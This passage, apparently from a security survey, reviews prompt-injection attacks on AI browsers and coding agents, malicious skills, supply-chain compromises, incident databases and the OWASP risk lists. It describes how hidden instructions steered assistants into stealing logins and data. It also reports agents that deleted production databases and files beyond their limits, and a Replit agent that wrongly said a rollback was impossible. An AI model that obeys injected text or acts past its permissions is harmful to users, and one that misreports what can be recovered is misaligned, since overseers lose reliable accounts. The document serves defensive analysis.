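The researchers estimate that their proposed defences would reduce every risk to medium or below. They rescored the likelihood on the assumption that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. The new average is 7/6 (about 1.17), just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the critical-impact scenarios to high risk. The estimate is a reasonable target for defenders, but confirming it would require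 testing new attacks on the repaired product.

### Browsers that act for the user

An AI browser has an assistant that can read pages, click and type, often on sites where the user is logged in. Perplexity released its Comet browser on 9 July 2025. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported an attack to Perplexity sixteen days later and published the details on 20 August.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which an attacker hid instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that conceals text until the reader clicks on it. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, it instead looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity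 account.

Perplexity made an initial fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and SQ Magazine reported that Perplexity had confirmed a fix. Brave later added that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that text hidden in an image could also control Comet when the user took a screenshot of the image. In another browser, Fellou, a hostile website could control the assistant if the user merely asked it to go there. Brave published these findings on 21 October, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas.

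Reports of attacks on Atlas followed within a week. Akamai's *9 Best AI Browsers of 2025* describes one in which a hostile site used the user's existing ChatGPT login to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. A later request could lead the AI to run malicious code. Akamai, which sells browser security, also reports that Atlas blocked only 5.8% of real malicious pages in tests. A new browser can therefore lack protection that users had in their old one, apart from any risks its assistant adds.

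### Why the separation between websites does not help

Browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy. A page's origin is its protocol, host name and port number. If a script on one page tries to read data from another, the browser compares the two origins and refuses unless all three parts match. A hostile page therefore can't read the webmail open in the next tab.

The policy restricts scripts but leaves users free to copy text from one site to another, and the assistant can do the same. It can read the user's webmail, keep the text in its working history and type it into a different site without any script making a forbidden request. An instruction hidden in a page can direct the assistant through all of these steps.

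How much the assistant can reach varies by product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven AI browsers and found that their designs varied widely. In the least restrictive, an attacker who succeeded with a prompt injection could use the assistant to steal content from other sites.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often AI assistants copied private data from one web page to another. The assistant first handled private information on one page, such as an insurance account, and then did a harmless task on a page with a hidden prompt injection. The researchers counted a violation only if the assistant wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. For Atlas, running GPT-5.5, their results add up to 99 violations in 150 runs (66%). This figure is rough because they used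 artificial pages and ran each combination of pages only three times. It applies only when the private data is already in the assistant's history.

Without an injection, visits to separate pages caused no leaks. But even with no attacker involved, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data every time one site's page appeared in a frame inside another and the user asked for a summary in a text box on the outer page. The assistant summarised everything it could see, which copied the inner site's data to the outer site.

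Wang and colleagues propose labelling everything the assistant reads with its origin and carrying that label over to whatever the assistant writes. If the label doesn't match the destination, the browser asks the user before continuing. In BrowserOS, this eliminated violations on their test and added 2–6% to the running time. The method depends on users reading the warnings, and people often want an assistant in order to move information between sites.

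### What the makers measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for a Chrome extension that lets its Claude models operate the browser. It has used several different tests since August 2025:

| Published | Test | Model | Attack success before added safeguards | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases, acting without approval | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific attack types | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
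| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | – | About 1% |
| 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described even 1% as a "meaningful risk".

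The measured success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 varied greatly between tests. With the safeguards of November 2025, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time on that month's test and 16.7% on the harder one. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning setting and how it graded results. Still, the 1% figure would have given a customer little idea of how the product would cope with better attackers.

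Opus 5 was much more resistant on the same harder test, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes the progress to probes that scan web content for injections, a classifier that compares each action with the user's request, and training on a growing library of attacks. All the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic retired its original test because none of its attacks still worked against the newest models.

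The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 again failed, this time in all 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. An adaptive attacker could also succeed more often than a random sample of attacks would.

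*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser assistant. The model tries an injection in a simulator, studies how the assistant reasons and acts, and then improves the attempt. In one attack it found, an email made the assistant send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the assistant against such attacks but gave no success rates, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the assistant logged out of websites unless the task requires a login.

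Outside researchers kept finding attacks in 2026. In June the security company LayerX tricked AI browsers by presenting its requests as part of a game. All six tools it tested leaked data, and most of the makers had not fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). On 5 August another company, Zenity Labs, showed an attack on five products, including Atlas, Comet and Claude in Chrome. Callahan reports that the attack worked as soon as the assistant visited a compromised page and that some makers declined to patch it. These demonstrations don't establish how often an attack would succeed, so they are consistent with a low measured success rate.

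### Flaws around the assistant

Even a model that resisted every injection would still depend on the browser to deliver the right commands. Researchers at Forever Security demonstrated an attack called BragJack, in which a malicious browser extension sends the attacker's orders to the browser's AI assistant. It worked on the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and on Claude in Chrome. The assistants received the orders as normal requests from the user, so there was no hidden instruction to detect. In Comet, the researchers had the assistant summarise the user's last five emails and send the summary to another address. The attack is harder to carry out because the victim must already have installed the extension. Google and Microsoft had fixed the flaws in Chrome and Edge by the time the work appeared, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions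 IA de Chrome, Edge*.

Developers can also weaken a browser when they build it into an AI product. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports flaws that Forever Security found in five coding assistants. A normal browser doesn't let a page stored on the computer read the user's other files. Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop had relaxed this rule so the AI could preview a project. As a result, one click on a page in a malicious project could expose passwords and keys stored anywhere on the disk.

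Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever Security's reports because their products ask users whether they trust a project before opening it. Forever Security's Gal Weizman replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it. Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security, another company, filed one day after Forever Security's. As of 29 October 2026, Codex and VS Code had no fix.

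## Agents that act over many steps

The coding assistants that Forever Security examined are agents. Besides previewing projects, they edit files, run commands and may work for hours without asking the user anything.

An agent makes tool calls in a loop. The model receives the user's goal and a record of what has happened so far, plans its next step and writes a call, such as a command to run a project's tests. It then reads the result and chooses what to do next. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

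A chatbot's user can read each answer before acting on it. An agent uses each result directly to decide its next step, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The security company Adversa AI relays a June 2025 account from a user of the code editor Cursor, who had turned on a mode that runs commands without approval. According to the user, the agent was moving a project to a different web framework and tried to delete some old files. When that failed, it deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor itself.

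Long runs also make rare mistakes likely. Suppose an agent does something irreversible at one step in 10,000 and each task takes 100 steps. The chance of at least one such mistake in 50 tasks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 39\%.$$

This assumes that the steps are independent, but real steps aren't. An agent that reads an error message can often fix its own mistake, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

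### Memory, credentials and other agents

An injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, but stored text can bring it back. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. A hostile email can stay in a mailbox until a search retrieves it, as in EchoLeak. An instruction in the assistant's long-term memory is more reliable, because the software loads it into every session. Rehberger demonstrated a memory attack on ChatGPT in September 2024, using a web page that the assistant had browsed. A month later, he planted a memory that made ChatGPT keep fetching new commands from GitHub, so he could change the attack after it had begun.

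Users can't enter a password at every step when an agent works unattended, so they give it keys and logged-in accounts in advance. Anyone who takes control of the agent can then use all of them. The same access also lets the agent do more damage by mistake.

Agents also read what other agents write. Brodt and colleagues list a March 2024 demonstration called Morris II, in which a hostile email made an AI email assistant copy the injection into its outgoing messages, where other assistants would read it. A filter that checks only outside material may miss text from another agent.

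Bad input can come from a mistake as well as an attack. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page records a report by the investor Matt Shumer from 10 July 2026. He had asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up some files. A second agent reviewing the work reportedly got the location of his home directory wrong and ran a command to delete it. Shumer stopped the process after it had removed most of his files. OpenAI later confirmed reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

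### Failures without an attacker

Nobody attacked Shumer's computer, so a filter for hostile instructions would have had nothing to detect. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that US guidance published on 16 October 2026 treats such cases separately. The guidance uses the term "control incident" when a highly capable agent takes a significant action that exceeds its limits without direction from an operator or an adversary.

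The best-known early case involved Replit, a platform whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody should change the working system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July 2025.

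The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, so a user who had checked it would have had reason to doubt the agent. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this explanation is text generated after the event and is poor evidence of what went wrong.

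The freeze was apparently just an instruction to the model, with nothing in the platform to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had been able to delete live production data. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit the agent's access and make it easier for users to recover data, so they would help regardless of what caused the deletion.

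Similar failures continued with newer models. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene.

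A human can also pass on an agent's mistake. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a software vendor's list of failures, describes an internal Meta agent that posted advice on a company forum without its user's approval. A second employee followed the advice, which led to a data breach.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reached real outside systems during tests, as Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reports.

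*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records, of which 92 are failures with no adversary, 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, and 285 are research demonstrations or flaws reported to a vendor. Real harm occurred in 184 cases, and 87 of those (47%) had no adversary. The catalogue also covers physical autonomous systems, so the 47% figure is not for software agents alone. People may also be more likely to report an agent's mistake once it has done damage, which would raise the share.

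### Attacks on coding agents

Coding agents have no single launch date, because companies gradually added agent features to existing code editors. The earliest attack on a coding agent that Brodt and colleagues list is from 23 April 2025, when the security company Trail of Bits described how a malicious MCP server could steal a user's conversation history. The gap between launch and attack is clearer for agents that operate a computer. Anthropic opened its version to the public in October 2024, and Rehberger demonstrated an attack on it the same month.

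Attackers can also tamper with the agent's software before the user installs it. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor VS Code. According to Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (23 July 2025), an attacker obtained an access token with excessive permissions and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The automated release process then included that code in version 1.84.0.

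The attacker's code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool when the extension started, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The attacker evidently wanted the victims' own AI tool to do the damage. A syntax error stopped the call, and AWS said no customer's system had changed. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0.

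INCIBE lists the flaw as medium severity, at 5.1 out of 10, but that score is for code that an error kept from working. Without the error, the same release could have affected every user who installed it. The weakness was in how Amazon published its software, so testing the model only for prompt injection would not have found it.

The product had prompt-injection problems too. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from 7 October, responds to findings Rehberger published on his blog. If a user accessed a malicious file with a chat session open, the assistant could run commands such as `find`, `grep` and `echo` without human confirmation. These commands look harmless because people mostly use them to search or display text. Claude Code's exception for `ping` was based on a similar assumption that the command was harmless.

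An attack on another coding assistant, Cline, combined prompt injection with a tampered release. According to an analysis by the company grith.ai, cited by the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), Cline's developers used an agent to sort bug reports, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing one. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title included an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, a second agent, OpenClaw, was installed with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

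### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source agent released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and can act without waiting for a prompt. According to Krebs on Security, people adopted it rapidly, and Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, registered more than 1.5 million agents in less than a week. That figure counts accounts, so it is a poor estimate of how many people use OpenClaw.

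The agent is most useful when it can manage a person's email and calendar, browse the web, run programs and send messages through services such as WhatsApp. An installation with all of this access has every element of the lethal trifecta from the start. Giving the agent a separate mailbox or running it in a virtual machine would limit the damage from an attack, but James Wilson of the security news show Risky Business told Krebs on Security that many users simply run it on their laptops.

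Some owners had also left OpenClaw's administration page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of such pages in a quick search. An intruder could read months of private messages and the configuration file, which held every password and key the agent used, and could alter what the agent showed its owner. Leaving an administration page unprotected is an old mistake, and exploiting it requires no prompt injection, but here one page could give an intruder access to all of a person's connected accounts.

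OpenClaw's users can download skills from a store called ClawHub. Skills are packages that let the agent work with other applications. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills, disguised as tools for cryptocurrency trading and wallets, between 27 and 29 January 2026, two to three months after OpenClaw's release. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates Koi Security's discovery of a larger campaign to 1 February.

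The estimates grew quickly, though they don't measure the same thing:

- Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.
- Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.
- By 5 February researchers had linked 1,184 malicious skills to just 12 accounts, and one account had uploaded 677 of them, as VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports.

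The last count suggests that a few people published most of the problematic skills. ClawHub made this easy by letting anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish. The percentages describe all the skills in the store, so a user who installed only popular ones may have faced a very different risk.

Of the 341 skills Koi Security identified, 335 claimed to need other software first, which was in fact Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Unit 42 explains that a malicious skill could also do harm without such a program, because OpenClaw did not isolate skills from the agent's permissions. A skill's instructions could direct the agent to use the files, commands and accounts it already had access to.

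OpenClaw could also do damage without malicious skills. In late February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her installation to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. As with Replit's code freeze, the safeguard was an instruction in the model's input, and nothing outside the model blocked the deletions.

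### Prompt injection as a malware lifecycle

Security analysts often divide a conventional cyberattack into stages, from the first break-in to the final theft. Brodt and colleagues apply the same idea to AI applications in their January 2026 paper. They argue that prompt injection has become the first step of "promptware", malicious software written as prompts, and they map 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 onto seven stages. Counting the entries in their list gives the following totals:

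| Stage | What happens | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12 cases) | 2025 to January 2026 (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The hostile prompt enters the model's input | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Privilege escalation | The prompt gets past the model's rules or another control | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model find out what it can reach | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive for later use | 0 | 5 | 12 |
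| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Action on objective | The attacker steals data or does other harm | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| **Cases with four or more stages** | | **0** | **7** | **15** |

No case had more than five stages. The number of cases with at least four stages is 21 in the paper's abstract and 15 in its introduction, but the list contains 22. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can skip or combine stages, so the model is a way to organise an analysis rather than a fixed sequence.

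The rise from 2023 is smaller than it looks. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an email that spread through an address book and an injection that survived a reset. Brodt and colleagues include that paper in their list but record neither persistence nor lateral movement for it, perhaps because the experiments used a mock application. Yet their 2024 entries include attacks on an unnamed "GenAI-powered app" and a generic multi-agent system. If they had counted the 2023 experiments in the same way, that year would have had at least one attack with more than three stages.

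Their definition of persistence is also broad. It covers an email that waits in a mailbox, as in EchoLeak, but they don't apply it to the poisoned web pages of 2023, which also waited for a visitor. Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, who choose their targets partly for novelty, so the count shows what people have managed to do to these products but not how often criminals do it.

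The increase probably reflects a real change in the applications. An attack can persist only in a product that stores data, and spread only from one that is linked to other programs. Coding assistants, which can run commands and often hold credentials, account for seven of the 21 most recent cases and none of the earlier ones. New products also attract attention quickly. In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched its agent Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor used a poisoned skill file to make the agent send out a user's files.

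### What incident databases can show about frequency

Several organisations now count agent incidents. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, ITWeb and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) report on four collections besides the one by Kumar and colleagues. Their totals vary widely:

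| Collection | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry (Kumar and colleagues) | 2022 to 5 September 2026 | 487, of which 184 with real harm | Attacks, failures, reported flaws, demonstrations |
| Orca AI Incident Archive (Mynavi News) | December 2024 to 22 September 2026 | 354, of which 127 with confirmed harm | Incidents and flaws, but also research and 70 policy records |
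| Manifold Security's ledger (IT Brew) | July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 | Harmful actions that the agent's operator did not intend |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database (ITWeb) | Since 2022 | 30 | Incidents with autonomous agents, such as deletions and intrusions |
| Loss of Control Observatory (OECD) | July 2026 alone | Over 300 | Reports of AI systems that escaped control, lied, ignored instructions or did harm |

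These totals can't be turned into failure rates because no collection has the number of tasks that agents carried out. The Orca archive holds 121 records for 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 10 to 26. If agent use grew faster than that, the risk per task may have fallen. More press attention or a more thorough search for recent cases could also explain part of the increase.

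Even the share of incidents that caused harm depends on which sources the compilers used. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Rehberger's blog supplied 75 of those records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

A comparison by level of autonomy is just as unreliable. Real harm appears in 8% of the records for assistants that need approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to autonomy, so it is not strong evidence for keeping a human in charge. The approval group consists almost entirely of researchers' findings, with only one attack in the wild and one failure without an adversary, while the autonomous group has 33 events of these two kinds.

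The databases also miss incidents that companies keep private or fail to notice. METR, which evaluates AI models, acknowledges in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that far more severe cases may exist. According to Digital Trends, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed and some of them ordinary internal tests. Companies in Manifold's ledger took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, so counts for the most recent months are probably too low.

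Even when a company discloses an incident, the cause may remain unclear. Only 24% of the cases in Manifold's ledger included a full account of the root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public reports leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. Without those records, an investigator may be unable to tell a hidden prompt injection from a model's own mistake.

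Incident records are more useful for finding gaps in security tests, because a single documented case shows that a kind of failure can happen. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection in agents. The test cases cover only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces. They also all begin with an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a production database during ordinary use.

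## Why lists of AI security risks go out of date

A risk list can only include failures that its writers know about or expect, so it can have the same gaps as a set of test cases. OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, which has gone through three editions, shows how such a list goes out of date.

OWASP (2023) chose the entries in its first LLM Top 10 by vote. A group of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active, spent a month proposing threats, wrote up 43 and cut them to ten over several rounds. The text needed revision almost immediately, and OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) reports that the project dealt with 35 suggestions in about two months. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026.

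### Three editions compared

The numbers in this table are ranks.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Same name |
| 2 Insecure Output Handling | 5 Improper Output Handling | 10 | New name in 2025 |
| 3 Training Data Poisoning | 4 Data and Model Poisoning | 5 | New name in 2025 |
| 4 Model Denial of Service | 10 Unbounded Consumption | 6 | New name and wider scope in 2025 |
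| 5 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 Supply Chain | 4 | Shorter name in 2025 |
| 6 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Same name |
| 7 Insecure Plugin Design | – | – | No separate entry after 2023 |
| 8 Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Same name |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | 7 | New name in 2025 |
| 10 Model Theft | – | – | No separate entry after 2023; Unbounded Consumption now covers model cloning |
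| – | 7 System Prompt Leakage | 8 Hidden Context Exposure | New in 2025, new name in 2026 |
| – | 8 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 | New in 2025 |

OWASP replaced two of the ten original categories in its 2025 edition, and the other eight have successors there. In 2026 OWASP kept all ten and renamed one, but only the top two stayed at the same rank. The categories that carried over moved by an average of 2.25 places in 2025 and 1.8 in 2026.

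These counts understate the change, because OWASP also changed what the names cover. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video and instructions that persist in memory. The scope of at least four other entries has changed too. A company that reports testing for prompt injection in both years may have tested for quite different things.

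Some new entries also describe risks that earlier versions covered under another heading. OWASP (2024) added System Prompt Leakage because incidents had shown that developers could not count on the system prompt staying secret. But the 2023 document already described an attacker asking a model to repeat its system prompt, as an example of prompt injection.

### What happened to the plug-in category

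OWASP added Insecure Plugin Design to its list a few months after OpenAI announced ChatGPT plug-ins, and the entry cited OpenAI's plug-in documentation. OWASP warned plug-in developers against accepting free text or raw database commands without checks, and against treating everything the model sends as the user's own request. It recommended using a separate field of a fixed type for each input and giving plug-ins as little access as possible.

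OWASP removed the category in November 2024, the month Anthropic released MCP. OpenAI had withdrawn plug-ins earlier that year. In its announcement, OWASP explained the additions to the list but not this removal. Part of the subject evidently moved to *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which uses the general word "extensions" and notes that vendors call them tools, skills or plug-ins. That wording still fits the malicious skills that attackers uploaded to OpenClaw's store in 2026.

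It made sense to drop a name tied to a discontinued product, but developers kept making the mistakes that entry described. Many flaws in MCP servers come from tool code that runs what the model passes to it without checking. The 2023 advice about typed inputs applies directly to these flaws, but someone writing an MCP server in 2025 would have found no entry with an obviously relevant name. The closest was Improper Output Handling, which covers model output that reaches other software unchecked. OWASP has since moved that entry to last place on its list.

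### Excessive Agency and the separate agent list

Excessive Agency means that an application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires, so a bad output from the model can cause damage. The definition applies whatever caused the bad output, so it covers both an email assistant that obeys a hostile message and the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's live database with no attacker involved.

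The category rose from eighth to sixth in 2025 and to third in 2026. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file access were the norm. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert judgment and the incident record agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. Zenity sells security for agents, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but a ranking based on two sources of evidence is still better than the earlier ones, which relied on a single vote.

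Unbounded Consumption rose even further, from tenth to sixth, partly for the same reason. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. An agent stuck in a loop can therefore exhaust a budget even when no one is attacking it.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the high ranking of Excessive Agency. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. His objection applies to blanket restrictions, not targeted ones. Replit, for example, separated the development database from the live one, which left its agent free to repair code but kept the agent's mistakes away from customers' data.

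OWASP (2025) announced a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. Steve Wilson, who founded the original list, said that agents had moved from experiments to real deployments and brought "a different class of threats". The new list came out about fourteen months after Anthropic let the public try an agent that operates a computer.

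As Invicti explains, the 2026 edition draws a boundary between the two lists. The original covers a model used as a component of an application, and the agent list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory and affecting other systems. The boundary is hard to apply to a product that keeps changing. An assistant that only drafts replies looks like a component, but an update that lets it send them would bring it under the agent list as well.

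### Prompt injection in the incident data

In 2026 OWASP checked its vote against incident records for the first time. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Automated classifiers rated 6,639 (86%) as detailed enough to sort. OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter because it did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

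The two sources disagreed sharply about prompt injection. It came first in the vote, but raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. A plain average of ranks would therefore not have put it first. Even if it had come eleventh in the incident data, its combined rank would be

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5.$$

Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second overall. If that means it ranked second in both, it would score 2 on ranks alone and overtake the first-place entry. The final order must then depend on something other than ranks, such as the size of each entry's lead in the vote.

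OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", arguing that security teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This is plausible, but at least three other explanations would also account for the low count.

One possible reason for a low count is that the incidents are recorded under other headings. Suppose that 30 out of 100 recorded incidents began with an injected instruction. If the classifiers filed 20 of those under data disclosure, 8 under excessive agency and 2 under prompt injection, the published count for prompt injection would be 2, and the attack would look rarer than it was.

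The choice of databases could also affect which risks a list includes. A vulnerability catalogue lists flaws in particular products, whereas every language model is open to prompt injection to some degree. OpenAI marked one of Johann Rehberger's reports "won't fix", and he published many of his findings on his blog. A collection that leaves out such blogs would probably contain fewer prompt injections.

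Criminals may also have easier methods. Most of the malicious OpenClaw skills that Koi Security found relied on a conventional program that steals data, and small scans of MCP servers found no confirmed cases of hidden instructions. If this is the main reason, practitioners may be overrating the present danger.

The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's own account. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which would tend to increase successful attacks. Companies also work hard to keep data confidential, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks high in the incident record.

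Two checks would help separate these explanations. OWASP could label the same 6,639 records by how each incident began, which would show how many injections the present categories hide. Figures for blocked attempts would show whether defences are keeping the count down. Until then, the low count is weak evidence for either strong defences or a small risk.

### What makes a list age

Product names are the most visible reason these lists go out of date, but narrow technical names, such as OWASP's System Prompt Leakage, can have the same effect. Besides the system prompt, models now receive tool descriptions, retrieved company policies and other text that the user doesn't see. Someone could protect the system prompt and still expose the rest, so OWASP renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to design applications as if outsiders can discover all of this text.

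Past experience can also mislead the people who vote. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. Invicti suggests that many teams still picture a chatbot user who believes a wrong answer. A newer product, such as a coding assistant, might invent a security flaw and file an urgent report, and an engineer could then spend three hours looking for the flaw. The harm could be greater if the assistant had permission to change live systems.

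However, the incident record has its own bias, because it draws partly on a database of harms, where a false answer may be easier to recognise than a hidden instruction. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded injections to good defences, and the high number of recorded errors to neglect of that risk. Both explanations could be right, but if OWASP finds a new explanation each time the data disagree with the vote, the data can hardly ever show that the vote was wrong.

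Incident records also arrive late. Microsoft, for example, published its advisory on EchoLeak about five months after researchers reported the flaw. An edition published in August 2026 can therefore contain little about products released that summer, such as ChatGPT Work. Practitioners may hear of unpublished cases sooner, which is one argument for keeping a vote.

The list's fixed length can also make a risk look less important than it is. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened it to include software that automatically loads images and other resources named in a model's answer. EchoLeak sent data out this way. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because the others had become more urgent, not because the risk had shrunk. A company that treats tenth place as low priority could fail to block this way of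 sending data out.

### Sorting by source, failure and harm

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposes a classification that would avoid some of this confusion. It criticises flat lists that put prompt injection next to unauthorised access, because the first is a source of risk and the second is a consequence, and one incident can easily involve both.

The scheme labels each unsafe run of an agent with one of 8 risk sources, one of 11 failure modes and one of 10 kinds of real-world harm. These 29 labels allow 880 combinations, though many will never occur.

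Here is how three cases could look under the scheme, alongside the OWASP entries from 2026 that might apply to each:

| Case | Source | Failure mode | Harm | Possible OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Indirect prompt injection | Unauthorised disclosure | Privacy | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Improper Output Handling |
| A poisoned tool description makes an agent copy emails | Tool description injection | Over-privileged action | Privacy | Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, Excessive Agency |
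| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Internal failure of the agent | Over-privileged action | System integrity | Excessive Agency |

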